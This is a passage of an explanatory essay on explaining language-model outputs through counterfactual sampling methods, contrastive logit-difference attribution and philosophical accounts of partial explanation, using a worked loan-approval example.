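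- "Refer" has a chance of 0.30 without the default, and 3/14 of that comes from runs that gave "refer" before. The remaining 0.30 − 3/14 = 3/35 must come from runs that gave "reject", and (3/35)/0.60 = 1/7.
- This leaves 1 − 1/3 − 1/7 = 11/21 of the rejections to become approvals.

The two groups get the noise in different ways. Chatzi and colleagues use a Gumbel-max sampler from the start and save the generator's state at each token, which takes far less memory than saving a noise value for every token in the vocabulary. Ravfogel and colleagues start from a finished text and sample noise values that would have led the model to produce it. Because many sets of values would have produced the same text, they get a range of possible counterfactuals instead of one.

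Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other kinds of noise would give the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. They describe their choice of Gumbel noise as an appeal to precedent and defend it with the psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model of decision-making. In that model, each option has a fixed value plus its own independent random error, and people choose the option with the highest total. With more than two options, this produces softmax probabilities only if the errors have a Gumbel distribution. This result supports their choice only if we have reason to think that the language model selects outputs in the way Thurstone described.

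The Gumbel-max method may also have a more practical justification. Developers in the forum thread *Bug in torch.multinomial* trace an error in PyTorch's sampling function to the routine that generates exponential random numbers. Minus the logarithm of a standard exponential random number has a Gumbel distribution, so PyTorch may already draw tokens by a method equivalent to Gumbel-max. If so, Gumbel counterfactuals for models that use this function describe what the model's own sampler would have produced from the same noise. Beckers objects that the method replaces a model's sampler and treats the result as the same model, but his objection wouldn't apply to these models.

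### Drawing again

Beckers's own proposal represents the language model as a nondeterministic causal model, without noise variables. The causal model specifies how probable each value of a variable is, given the values of its direct causes. Two rules determine what would have happened in other circumstances. If all of a variable's direct causes keep their actual values, the variable keeps its actual value too. If any of them changes, we draw the variable again from the probabilities for the new combination of causes, regardless of its actual value.

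Every token in a reply depends on the entire prompt, so changing the prompt means drawing every token again. If we remove the default, the chances are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, whatever the model answered before. Anyone can find these counterfactuals by running the model on the changed prompt, even if it is a commercial model whose developers disclose nothing about its sampler.

| Method | After "reject": reject | refer | approve | After "refer": reject | refer | approve |
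|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Inverse transform, reject–refer–approve | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Inverse transform, refer–reject–approve | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Gumbel-max | 1/3 | 1/7 | 11/21 | 0 | 5/7 | 2/7 |

*Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models* (Haugh and Singal, 2022) describes a framework that covers both kinds of method. It gives every possible situation its own random number. If these numbers are independent, the one behind the actual answer provides no information about the others, so the effect is the same as drawing again. If they are all equal, the result is inverse-transform sampling. There are many arrangements in between, and all of them produce every answer with the right probability, so nobody can tell which arrangement is correct from a model's outputs, however many they collect.

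A fresh draw can make an irrelevant change appear to matter. Suppose the applicant had typed an extra space that left all the probabilities as they were. By Beckers's rules, there is a 40 percent chance that the answer would then not have been "reject". In Beckers's more extreme example, there are 1,000 equally likely values, and a fresh draw after such a change would give a different value 99.9 percent of the time. Most people would say that the change makes no difference. Comparing the probabilities before and after the change avoids the mistake, but it again explains a probability rather than the output.

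### The probability of necessity

Courts often have to decide whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's conduct. Haugh and Singal imagine an insurer that wrongly refuses to pay for a woman's breast cancer scans. She later dies of the disease, and a court wants to know how likely it is that the scans would have saved her. Judea Pearl calls this the probability of necessity. It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a certain factor, given that both occurred.

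Suppose the model rejects an applicant with a default. In general, probabilities like those in the loan example determine only a range for the probability that the model would have answered "refer" or "approve" if the application hadn't mentioned the default. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (2024) cites examples from Pearl that show this.

Out of a thousand equally likely settings of the random numbers, 600 give "reject" with the default and 200 give it without. The probability of necessity depends on how much these two groups overlap. If all 200 are among the 600, removing the default changes the answer in the other 400, and the probability is 400/600 = 2/3. But the 200 could all fall among the 400 settings that don't give "reject" with the default. Removing the default would then change all 600 rejections, and the probability would be 1. The probability of necessity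 for "reject" is therefore between 2/3 and 1.

Tian and Pearl prove the general formula. If p is the probability of the outcome with the factor and q is its probability without it, then

max(0, p − q) / p ≤ PN ≤ min(p, 1 − q) / p

This assumes that nothing influences both the presence of the factor and the way the outcome responds to it. The assumption holds here because the generator's numbers are independent of the application's contents, though it is often false in medical data. With p = 0.60 and q = 0.20, the formula gives 0.40/0.60 = 2/3 and 0.60/0.60 = 1.

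All three fixed-noise methods in the table give 2/3, the lowest possible value, and a fresh draw gives 0.80. A sampler that sorts the answers from most to least probable before laying them along the line gives 1. With the default, "reject" comes first and covers 0 to 0.60. Without it, "reject" comes last and covers 0.80 to 1. No number falls in both ranges, so every rejection depends on the default.

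With all these methods, removing the default reduces rejections in a thousand runs from 600 to 200. With a fresh draw, 480 of the 600 rejections become other answers, and 80 of the other 400 answers become rejections. With the sorted sampler, all 600 rejections become other answers, and 200 of the other 400 become rejections.

So if an attribution correctly reports that the default tripled the risk of rejection, from 0.20 to 0.60, the applicant can conclude that the rejection more probably than not depended on the default, whichever sampler the lender used. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often held a defendant responsible when exposure more than doubles a risk, and that the lower bound supports this practice, because a doubled risk means a probability of necessity of at least ½. If the sampler is deterministic, though, the rejection either depended on the default or it didn't, and the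 bound doesn't show which.

For "refer", the formula gives a range from 0 to 1, so the probabilities don't help us determine whether the default was necessary. The two inverse-transform orders give the two extremes. The default could therefore have an attribution score of zero for "refer" and still have made the difference in every referral. The range for "approve" is also 0 to 1, but we can narrow that one if we accept a further assumption.

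### Counterfactual stability

That assumption is counterfactual stability, which Oberst and Sontag (2019) introduced in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. They wanted to know which patients an automated treatment policy would have saved or killed, and found that inverse-transform sampling could give strange answers. In one example, the second of four outcomes occurs. A different action would have left that outcome's probability at 0.25 and lowered the third outcome's from 0.30 to 0.25. Yet when the outcomes are listed in one particular order, inverse-transform sampling implies that the different action would have led to the third outcome.

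Stability rules this out. Let pᵢ be the original probability of the outcome that occurred and pᵢ′ its probability after the change, and let pⱼ and pⱼ′ be the same for some other outcome. If

pᵢ′ / pᵢ ≥ pⱼ′ / pⱼ

then the change would not have replaced outcome i with outcome j. In other words, another outcome can take over only if its probability has grown by a larger factor. Chatzi and colleagues give the example of a model that chooses token A with a probability of 0.6 and B with 0.4. If it drew A, and a change raises A to 0.7 and lowers B to 0.3, it would still have drawn A.

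Removing the default multiplies the probability of "reject" by 1/3, "refer" by 1 and "approve" by 5. Stability therefore requires that an approval would have remained an approval and that a referral would not have become a rejection. The sorted sampler violates the second requirement. It gives "refer" for random numbers from 0.60 to 0.90 with the default but "reject" for numbers above 0.80 without the default, so a third of the referrals would have become rejections. For that sampler, it would be true that mentioning the default saved those applicants from rejection, which is hard to believe.

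If we assume stability, the probability of necessity for "reject" is exactly 2/3, because no other answer can turn into "reject". For "approve", it is 0. But stability doesn't determine much else. Both inverse-transform orders in the table satisfy it in this example, and so does Gumbel-max. By the formulas in *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025), stability allows the chance that a rejected application would have got "refer" to be anything from 0 to 1/2, and the two orders again give the extremes. Haugh and Singal showed that Gumbel-max is not the only general method that satisfies stability, which answered a question raised by Oberst and Sontag.

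Haugh and Singal also show that stability can allow results it seems designed to prevent. Suppose that untreated patients have a bad, better or best outcome with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, that treatment changes these to 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and that doctors know the treatment never makes anyone worse. If an untreated patient has the "better" outcome, stability allows that treatment would have given this patient the "bad" one, because treatment multiplies the probability of "better" by 2/3 and leaves that of "bad" unchanged. Haugh and Singal conclude that people should justify stability with knowledge of the subject.

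### Beckers's case against stability

Beckers regards stability as a bias towards outputs close to the original, which suits some purposes but not others. It is a poor fit for finding small changes to a prompt that would have altered the output, because it favours the original output. When the original answer was "reject", all the stable methods in the table give a 1/3 chance of the same answer without the default, compared with 0.20 for a fresh draw.

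Whether this is a bias depends on one's view of the draw. If the sampler actually used a number that would have given "reject" either way, then a method that returns that result is correct, and a fresh draw overstates the default's importance. Beckers's criticism works only if there is no fact about what the same noise would have produced, or if that fact doesn't matter.

Another criticism is that Gumbel-max makes assumptions beyond stability. In Beckers's example, a model draws the second of three values, and a change to the input would give the three values probabilities of 0.4, 0 and 0.6. Stability excludes neither the first nor the third value, but Gumbel-max gives them probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65. Beckers thinks nothing we learned from the draw justifies this shift. A defender could reply that the draw did tell us something about the noise, but only if the sampler really had the kind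 of noise Gumbel-max assumes.

Beckers suggests enforcing stability without noise by drawing again from only the answers that stability allows. After "refer", the allowed answers are "refer" and "approve", so their chances become 0.30/0.80 = 3/8 and 0.50/0.80 = 5/8. After "reject", all three answers are allowed and the chances stay at 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50. After "approve", only "approve" is allowed.

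This rule is simple and works with any sampler, but its totals over many runs don't match the model's rejection rate. For a thousand runs with the default, it implies that 0.20 × 600 = 120 would have ended in "reject" without the default, and that none of the others would have. The model rejects 200 in a thousand applications without a default, and the fixed-noise methods and the plain fresh draw all give that number. Beckers presents the rule as a deliberate bias for particular tasks, and it is unsuitable for counting the rejections that the default caused.

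### What fixed noise is good for

Keeping the noise fixed is useful for comparing two inputs, even if there is no fact about what output the same noise would have produced. Suppose the lender runs pairs of applications, one with the default and one without, to estimate how much the default raises the rejection rate. For each pair it records 1 if only the application with the default gets "reject", −1 if only the other does, and 0 otherwise. The average is 0.40 with either independent draws or fixed noise, but the variance of a single pair is 0.40 with independent draws and 0.24 with any of the table's three fixed-noise methods. The lender therefore needs 40 percent fewer pairs with fixed noise to get the same precision. If a change, such as an extra space, doesn't affect the probabilities, fixed noise gives a difference of zero for every pair.

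Chatzi and colleagues used the approach to look for bias in Llama 3 8B-Instruct. They had the model invent census records for 114 people, then changed the sex in each record and regenerated the rest with the same noise. Income stayed the same or fell for most of the men changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most of the women changed to men. This pattern wasn't visible in the original records, because the median income was the same for both sexes. Fresh draws would show the same average effect with enough repetitions, but fixed noise makes it visible in fewer records.

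They also had the model write a story about a sea captain called Lyra, then renamed her Maeve in the first sentence. The new story departed from the original after a few words with fresh noise, but followed it for several sentences with the original noise. It then diverged when Maeve reached an island and wished for the return of a lost love, who never appears in Lyra's story. Because the noise was the same, the new ending must come from the change of name and its effects on later words. Across 4,000 altered replies from each of two models, the text stayed closer to the original with fixed noise than with fresh noise. In a test on Llama, inverse-transform sampling also kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did, but less so than Gumbel-max.

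Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the prompt, using an editing method called MEMIT to make GPT-2 XL place the Louvre in Rome. To look for side effects, they had the original model continue 500 sentences from Wikipedia, inferred the noise behind each continuation and replayed it in the edited model. A perfectly targeted edit would have left nearly all of these continuations unchanged, but they changed by 10 to 15 percent, measured by the rewriting needed to turn one text into the other. Other techniques for altering models changed the continuations more. The choice of Gumbel noise affects the measured size of the side effects but not whether they exist, since with unchanged probabilities the replayed text would have been identical. The size also reflects how one changed word alters the words after it.

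*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos et al., 2026) uses inferred noise to show students how to improve their writing. The method takes a student's essay, finds noise that would have led a language model to write it, and replays that noise with a prompt for a better-scoring essay. The improved essay still resembles the student's own, and teachers found these versions more similar to the originals than those from other methods. But a student wrote the original essay, so the recovered noise never existed. The method works anyway, so success at producing similar texts is no evidence that Gumbel noise describes how a text came about.

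## Why this output rather than another

If a model marks a loan application "refer", the applicant might ask why the model referred it rather than approving it. Philosophers call such questions contrastive, and call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. Changing the foil can change the right answer. In an example from *Contrastive Explanation* (2012), Adam eats an apple because he is hungry. If he is hungry enough to eat anything Eve hands him, his hunger explains why he eats the apple rather than giving it back, but not why he eats it rather than a pear.

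People often leave the foil unstated. Sutton (2005), in *Models of Scientific Explanation*, gives the example "Why did Ms. R. kill Mr. R.?" If the speaker stresses "Ms. R.", a good answer might be that the conspirators drew straws and hers was the short one, but that doesn't answer the question if the speaker stresses "kill". "Why did the model refer this application?" is ambiguous in the same way. The default leaves the probability of "refer" at 0.30 but cuts the probability of "approve" from 0.50 to 0.10. So the default seems relevant to why the model drew "refer" rather than "approve", if such a question about a random draw has an answer at all.

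### Lewis's argument

In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history, meaning its causes, their causes and so on. Nobody could give the whole history, so every explanation is partial. Lewis also accepts causes that don't guarantee their effects, as long as the effect would have been much less probable without the cause.

According to Lewis, we answer a contrastive question by citing a part of the event's causal history that would not have belonged to the history of the alternative, had that happened instead. Lewis went to Melbourne in 1979 rather than to Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington because Monash University invited him. His liking for places with good philosophy, cool weather and plenty of trains also helped cause the trip, but it does not answer the question, because it would equally have helped cause a trip to any of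 the other places.

This distinction lets Lewis keep two beliefs that seem to conflict. We explain chance events all the time, yet we also think that if something was a matter of chance, there was no reason why it went one way rather than the other. Lewis says that both are right. A chance event has causes, so we can explain why it happened. But we can't explain why it happened rather than the alternative:

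1. The explanation would have to cite something in the event's causal history that would have been missing from the history of the alternative.
2. In a chance process, the same causes come before the outcome whichever way it goes.
3. So there is nothing to cite.

In the loan example, the application, the weights and the logits are the same whether a run ends in "refer" or "approve". Lewis adds that the probabilities make no difference, so even if "refer" had a chance of 0.99, nothing would explain why the model drew it rather than "approve".

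To hold this position, Lewis has to reject the requirement that whatever explains an event must also explain why it occurred rather than not. *Indeterministic Explanation* (2002) calls this the contrast class condition. Combined with Lewis's argument, it would leave every chance event unexplained.

The argument concerns real chance. If the draw used a pseudo-random number, that number is the kind of difference Lewis requires. But the applicant presumably hoped for a reason related to loans, and the number has nothing to do with them.

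### Hitchcock's reply

Hitchcock (1999), in *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, calls Lewis's kind of position "an untenable compromise". He argues that if we can explain chance events, we can also explain why they happened rather than their alternatives. Someone who asks why E happened rather than F takes for granted that one of them did. Hitchcock therefore sets every other outcome aside and asks whether a factor X still makes a difference to E:

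Pr(E | X & B & (E or F)) ≠ Pr(E | B & (E or F))

B stands for background facts, such as the rest of the application, and "or" means that exactly one of E and F occurred. If the inequality holds, X is relevant to why E happened rather than F.

Let E be "refer" and F be "approve". With the default, the model answers "refer" with probability 0.30 and "approve" with probability 0.10, so the probability of "refer" given one of these two answers is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. Without the default, it is 0.30/0.80 = 0.375. The right-hand side of the formula covers applications both with and without the default. If half of them mention it, "refer" and "approve" are equally common overall, so the right-hand side is 0.50. Since 0.75 is not 0.50, the default is relevant to the contrast, even though it leaves the probability of "refer" unchanged.

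This also answers Sutton's argument that an improbable outcome can't have a contrastive explanation. He holds that any reason for it to occur rather than more likely alternatives would show that we had got the probabilities wrong. But a reason can already be reflected in the probabilities. The default helped make "refer" three times as probable as "approve", and citing it doesn't require revising either figure.

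### The difference between two logits

For a language model, Hitchcock's conditional probability has a simple form. Softmax divides every token's exponential by the same sum, so the sum cancels when we compare two tokens. At temperature 1, with logits z_E and z_F,

Pr(E | E or F) = exp(z_E) / (exp(z_E) + exp(z_F)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_E − z_F)))

The last expression is the logistic function of the logit difference, z_E − z_F. It equals ½ when the two logits are equal and rises towards 1 as z_E increases relative to z_F. A change to the prompt therefore changes the conditional probability exactly when it changes the logit difference, and in the same direction.

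| Contrast | Conditional probability without the default | With the default | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reject" rather than "approve" | 0.29 | 0.86 | +2.71 |
| "reject" rather than "refer" | 0.40 | 0.67 | +1.10 |
| "refer" rather than "approve" | 0.375 | 0.75 | +1.61 |

The last column gives the logarithm of the factor by which the odds change. The default multiplies the odds of "reject" against "approve" by 15, from 2:5 to 6:1. It multiplies the odds of "refer" against "approve" by 5 and divides the odds of "refer" against "reject" by 3. These last two effects cancel, leaving the probability of "refer" unchanged, so an attribution of its log-probability alone gives the default a score of zero.

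The temperature affects whether the default makes "refer" more or less likely overall. It does not affect the direction of a contrastive score, because dividing the logit difference by the temperature changes its size but not its sign. For example, the default raises the conditional probability of "refer" against "approve" from 0.26 to 0.90 at temperature 0.5, and from 0.44 to 0.63 at temperature 2.

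Contrastive attribution divides a logit difference among the parts of the input, so with the right baseline it measures the quantity that Hitchcock's condition concerns. If the baseline is the same application without the default, the default scores +1.61 for "refer" rather than "approve". An all-zero baseline instead compares the application with no application, and the default's score could then differ.

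### Contrastive attribution in language models

Yin and Neubig (2022) introduced the approach for language models in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. Given "Can you stop the dog from", GPT-2 predicts "barking". Ordinary attribution methods usually give the most weight to the word just before the prediction. Here that word is "from", which helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing" but little else. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" rather than "crying", the contrastive method picked out "dog", and when they asked why "barking" rather than "walking", it picked out "stop".

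They adapted three existing methods. The simplest erases one input token at a time and computes

S(xᵢ) = [q(t | x) − q(t | x without xᵢ)] − [q(f | x) − q(f | x without xᵢ)]

where t is the predicted token, f is the foil and q is the model's output for a token. The other two methods use the gradient of q(t | x) − q(f | x).

To test whether the scores identified the right evidence, Yin and Neubig used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, which makes one of them ungrammatical. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves" and "Many teenagers were helping herself", for example, the relevant evidence is the word "teenagers". They ranked the input tokens by score and averaged the reciprocal of the relevant word's rank, so a perfect result would be 1. The contrastive version of erasure raised the average from 0.61 to 0.65 on GPT-2 and from 0.64 to 0.71 on GPT-Neo. Random scores averaged 0.58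 and 0.59. It was unclear which version did better when GPT-2 gave the higher probability to the ungrammatical word, though people often want explanations of such mistakes.

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted, and collected 4,000 answers. The students were right 61.4 percent of the time with no explanation, 63.1 percent with ordinary erasure scores and 64.6 percent with contrastive ones. They called the contrastive explanations useful 65 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the ordinary ones. When GPT-2's prediction was wrong, however, they were right only 52 percent of the time even with contrastive explanations, barely better than chance.

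The formula doesn't specify whether q is a logit or a probability, but the score depends on which it is. Suppose that erasing a sentence halves the probabilities of both "refer" and "approve", from 0.30 to 0.15 and from 0.10 to 0.05. The odds between them stay at 3 to 1, so the sentence is irrelevant to the contrast. Its score is zero if q is a logit, but 0.15 − 0.05 = +0.10 if q is a probability.

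In *The Unheard Alternative*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) studied how speech translation models choose between gendered words. The English sentence "I am curious" doesn't mark the speaker's gender, but an Italian translation has to use "curiosa" or "curioso". The researchers masked parts of the recording to find which sounds made the model choose one form over the other. When the model strongly prefers one form, the other's probability is too small to have much effect on the difference between the two probabilities. For English to French, maps of important sounds based on this difference had a correlation of 0.93 with maps that ignored the rejected form.

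They replaced the difference with

p(t) / (p(t) + p(f))

computed before and after masking. This is Hitchcock's conditional probability. The correlation with the non-contrastive maps fell to 0.33. When the researchers masked the 5 percent of the recording with the highest scores, the model switched from the feminine to the masculine form in over 70 percent of the cases where it still produced either. Masking switched masculine forms to feminine in only about 30 percent of cases. Conti and colleagues suggest that the masculine may be the model's default, in which case there would be no particular sound to remove.

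The method also has to handle words made of several tokens. The Italian masculine noun "professore" is also the beginning of the feminine "professoressa", so its probability as a word has to exclude the cases where the model continues to the longer word.

Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, applied logit differences to mistakes that small models made on standard tests of mathematics, coding, instruction following and agent tasks. For each mistake, they looked for the first wrong token and a replacement that would put the model back on a correct path. They required a logit difference above 1, which means odds of at least 2.7 to 1 in favour of the wrong token. They found a suitable pair for only 17 to 41 percent of the mistakes, depending on the test.

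In one case, the prompt forbade commas and the model used one anyway. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, and it clearly did in a larger model but not in the smallest one. The most common pattern on all four tests was too little weight on a relevant word. Masking about two of the highest-scoring tokens usually turned the model away from the mistake, but the researchers could not explain many of the mathematical errors, even after tracing the scores through the network's layers.

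Tan and colleagues used greedy decoding, which leaves nothing to chance, so a positive logit difference guarantees the choice between the two tokens and Lewis's argument doesn't apply. If the same models sampled at temperature 1, a logit difference of 1 in favor of the incorrect token would still produce the correct token in 27 percent of the draws that gave one of the two.

*Why this and not that?* (2025) defines a contrastive explanation as a small difference between two cases that, together with something they share, logically entails one outcome in the first case and the other outcome in the second. A greedy version of the loan model would have an explanation of this kind. It would always answer "reject" if the application included the default and "approve" if it didn't, so the presence or absence of the default, together with the rest of the application, would entail the answer. The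 sampling version has no such explanation, because no application entails an answer.

A model's output can also include a contrastive reason, for instance that one candidate lost to another for lack of some qualification. *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (2026) describes a way to test such a reason by supplying the missing fact and asking again to see whether the choice changes. It includes a control that adds text of the same length, because extra text alone can affect the choice. If the model's outputs are sampled, the test also needs a control that repeats the original question unchanged, since the choice can change by chance.

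### Whether Lewis's argument survives

Sober objects in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories* that Hitchcock's condition establishes relevance but not explanation. If a factor changes the probability of E given "E or F", it changes the probability of F too. So the default is equally relevant to why the model drew "approve" rather than "reject" and to the reverse, even though the default made approval less likely. We could fix this by requiring the factor to raise the odds of what happened, which we can already check from the sign of the change in the logit difference.

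Sober's requirements are stricter. The factor must cause E, cause F not to happen, and leave E more probable than F. He supports the last requirement with the example of a fair coin that lands heads. If the only other coin available was biased towards tails, choosing the fair coin made heads more likely, but that choice doesn't seem to explain why the coin landed heads rather than tails.

The default passes all three tests for "reject" rather than "approve". It fails for "reject" rather than "refer" and for "refer" rather than "approve", because the chance of "refer" stays at 0.30. But these failures depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 0.5, the default lowers the chance of "refer" and passes for "reject" rather than "refer". At 2, it raises that chance and passes for "refer" rather than "approve". Temperature can't change which of two answers the default favours, so it would be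 strange if it could determine whether the default explains the contrast between them.

Sober also doubts that we should always set the other outcomes aside. We can ask why Willie Sutton robbed banks rather than sweet shops without assuming he had only those two choices. This worry is less serious for softmax, since the odds between two tokens don't depend on any other token's logit.

A problem with Lewis's argument is its premise that the causal history would have been the same whichever outcome occurred. By his definition, the default is a cause of "reject" if the drop in probability from 0.60 to 0.20 without it is large enough. It is not a cause of "approve", which would have been more probable without it. So the default belongs to the causal history of a rejection but not to that of an approval, just as the Monash invitation would not have been a cause of a trip to Oxford.

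Lewis counts causes of causes too, but this doesn't make the default a cause of the approval by way of the logits. The approval depended on the network computing some logits, not these particular ones, and it would have done so without the default. So the argument, as it stands, doesn't rule out explaining why the model drew "reject" rather than "approve". It is stronger for why the model drew "refer" rather than "approve". The default is not a cause of either answer by Lewis's definition, so his account gives it no role in that contrast, while Hitchcock's condition does.

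Lewis was still right about the narrower claim that when a model draws its output by chance, nothing before the draw would have been absent if it had drawn "approve". The default, like everything else before the draw, is present in the approvals as well as the rejections. Hitchcock's condition explains why the odds are 6 to 1 instead of 2 to 5, but it doesn't identify anything that distinguishes this run from one that ended in "approve".

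Hitchcock doesn't need to supply it, because he is objecting to the combination of views. If the default can explain a rejection despite also being present when the model approved the loan, its presence in both cases is no reason to deny that it explains why the model drew "reject" rather than "approve". Woodward avoids the inconsistency by denying that the default explains either the rejection or why the model drew it rather than an approval, and accepting only an explanation of the odds. *The Explanation of Chance Events* takes a position between the two, arguing that a chance event can have a substantial explanation and still, in one sense, happen for no reason.

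An applicant who wanted approval can therefore learn that the default changed the odds from 5 to 2 in favour of approval to 6 to 1 against it. Of the runs that end in either "reject" or "approve", one in seven still ends in "approve". If the applicant asks why theirs wasn't one of those, the random number is the only thing left to cite.

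## What a partial explanation leaves out

Attributions are also incomplete for reasons other than chance. Even with greedy decoding, explaining a rejection by saying "the application mentioned a default" would leave out nearly everything the network did to reach it. More research can fill such gaps, and interpretability researchers now publish figures for how much of a model's behaviour their explanations recover. Before treating those figures as degrees of explanation, we need to know which fact about the output the researchers are trying to explain.

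### A slip of the pen

In *Aspects of Scientific Explanation*, Hempel borrows an example from Freud, who once wrote "Thursday, October 20th" among his notes for September. Freud had few patients at the time, and one had written to say she would arrive on October 20th. He explained the slip as a wish that she were already there. Hempel supplies the law this explanation seems to need: when people with a strong wish make a slip, the slip expresses the wish. Even if the law is true, it implies only that Freud would make some slip expressing his wish, not that he would write that date in that place.

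Hempel calls this a partial explanation because it accounts only for an outcome of a broader kind than the one described. He distinguishes it from an explanation that is merely brief. If we say that butter melted because someone put it in a hot pan, we leave out a law about butter, but anyone can add it, and then the melting follows. No addition that obvious would let us derive the exact date from Freud's wish.

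Hempel also distinguishes partial explanations from statistical ones. A statistical explanation doesn't imply its outcome, but he doesn't call it incomplete for that reason, since that would treat it as a failed deduction. It is partial only if it gives the probability of a weaker claim than the one we wanted to explain.

The definition of partial explanation is easy to satisfy. Suppose we can explain why a letter is a refusal, and the letter also contains a spelling mistake. We can then explain why it "is a refusal or contains a spelling mistake". Letters with spelling mistakes are a subclass of the letters that fit this description, so by the definition we have partially explained the mistake. Hempel points out this kind of trivial case but doesn't try to say what makes other partial explanations useful.

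### A refusal and its wording

As with Freud's slip, a partial explanation of a long reply can leave out its exact wording. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to forge a payslip, and it refuses in 99 percent of runs. Each refusal is 200 tokens long, and each token is an even choice between two acceptable words. There are then 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, equally likely refusals, each with a probability of about 6 in 10⁶¹. The request makes a refusal nearly certain but does not favor any one wording.

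An attribution could explain either the refusal or its wording, depending on the score it divides up. For example, the developer's instructions might ask for formal language. Without that instruction, the chatbot would refuse just as often, but each token of this reply would have had a probability of 0.4 instead of 0.5. If the user had asked for help reading a payslip instead of forging one, the chatbot would have refused only 1 percent of the time, and the style of its refusals would have been the same.

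| Part of the prompt | Change in log-probability of this exact reply | Change in log-probability of a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The request to forge a payslip | +4.6 | +4.6 |
| The instruction to write formally | +44.6 | 0 |

The style instruction scores almost ten times as high as the request to commit fraud when each is scored by its effect on the log-probability of the exact reply. This ranking is correct about the wording but useless to someone who wants to know why the chatbot refused. Averaging the log-probability over the reply's 200 tokens, as MExGen does, divides both scores by 200 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

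Hempel would say that "Why this output?" is not yet a proper question. He argues that nobody could completely explain the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79, because it has endless aspects, including which victims' remains are now in a museum in Naples. We can explain only facts that a sentence can state, such as that the eruption killed more than 1,000 people in Pompeii. Likewise, we can ask why a model's reply was a refusal, or why its third sentence mentioned the police, but we can't ask for an explanation of every aspect of the reply.

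The person asking for the explanation should choose the description of the output. If the explainer chooses it, they can always pick one so broad that the output was nearly certain to fit it, such as "a reply in English", and claim success.

### The ideal explanatory text

An explanation can also leave out things that are relevant to the outcome, however we describe that outcome. Railton (1981), in *Probability, Explanation, and Information*, imagines a complete, ideal explanatory text. It would include every cause of the outcome, the mechanisms at work and a derivation of each law from deeper theory, and it might be infinitely long. Scientists don't try to write such texts, but they would like to be able to write any part on request. A real explanation succeeds to the extent that it would help someone who hadn't seen the ideal text answer questions about it.

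Explanations lie on a continuum from less to more informative. Someone who learns that a muon (a short-lived particle) decayed because it was unstable can rule out that something knocked it apart, but learns little else. Learning that a weed survived because the herbicide left it a 5 percent chance of survival is more informative, and a textbook derivation of such a chance would be more informative still. "Because of the default" is close to the muon explanation, and "the default raised the probability from 0.20 to 0.60" is closer to the weed explanation.

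Railton admits that he has no way to measure how much of the ideal text an explanation conveys. By his definition, even the remark that the text contains more than 100 words conveys something, which he accepts, placing such remarks at the very bottom of the continuum. So we can rank clear cases, but his account gives us no basis for calling an explanation 80 percent complete.

The ideal text for a chance event contains no reason why one outcome occurred and not another. If the draw used a pseudo-random number, the text is deterministic and includes the seed, but Railton allows probabilities to convey information about deterministic processes too. In classical physics, gas molecules obey deterministic laws, and statistical arguments show that the gas would end up near equilibrium from a wide range of starting conditions. Similarly, the loan model's 0.60 means that about 60 percent of seeds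 would have led to "reject", so even someone who never learns the seed can learn something about how easily the answer could have been different.

### A number for goodness

Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, use a probability to measure how good a partial explanation is. They consider a person who knows that an outcome occurred but is unsure of the circumstances. A fact X that the person doesn't already know explains the outcome if X would be a cause of it in every situation the person considers possible where X is true. If X would be a cause in only some of those situations, it is a partial explanation. Its goodness is the probability that X was a cause, given that X is true and the outcome occurred.

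In their example, taken from Gärdenfors, Victoria has a tan. She may have gone to the Canary Islands, where it may have been sunny, and she may have gone to a tanning salon. If she went to the islands and it was cloudy, her tan came from the salon. Suppose the probability that it was sunny, given that she went and has a tan, is 0.9. Then her trip to the islands is a partial explanation with goodness 0.9, and "She went to the Canary Islands and it was sunny" is a complete one.

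Suppose someone knows that the loan model drew "reject" but hasn't seen the file. If the sampler orders the answers "reject", "refer", "approve", removing the default would change two thirds of the rejections of applications that mention it. The default's goodness is therefore 2/3, the same as its probability of necessity, and both can change with the sampler.

The missing third differs from the missing tenth in Victoria's case, where mentioning the sunshine completes the holiday explanation. No further fact about the application would complete the explanation of "reject". Halpern and Pearl recognise this difference and make it depend on the modeller, because an explanation may cite only variables that the modeller has put in the model. If the weather and the salon are both background, Victoria's tan has no complete explanation. Moving a background factor into the model can create an explanation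 where there was none, which they compare to introducing gods to explain puzzling events.

More strangely, moving the random number into the loan model makes the default count as a cause of rejections that would have happened without it. By Halpern and Pearl's definition, something can be a cause even if the outcome depends on it only when another variable in the model has a different value. If two arsonists each drop a match, and either match would burn down the forest, both matches are causes, because the fire would have depended on either one without the other. Suppose the random number was 0.10, so that the model would have drawn "reject" with or without the default. Once the number is a variable in the model, we may set it to 0.37, and at that value the answer depends on the default. The default then counts as a cause of this rejection, and of every other rejection of an application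 that mentions one. Its goodness rises from 2/3 to 1, although the software and the run are unchanged.

### From one activation to a circuit

Researchers who attribute outputs to activations have their own measures of completeness. Their basic experiment is activation patching, also called an interchange intervention:

1. Run the model on the input of interest, such as the application with the default.
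2. Run it on a comparison input, such as the same application without the default, and save the activations.
3. Run the first input again, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves, usually as a change in the difference between two logits.

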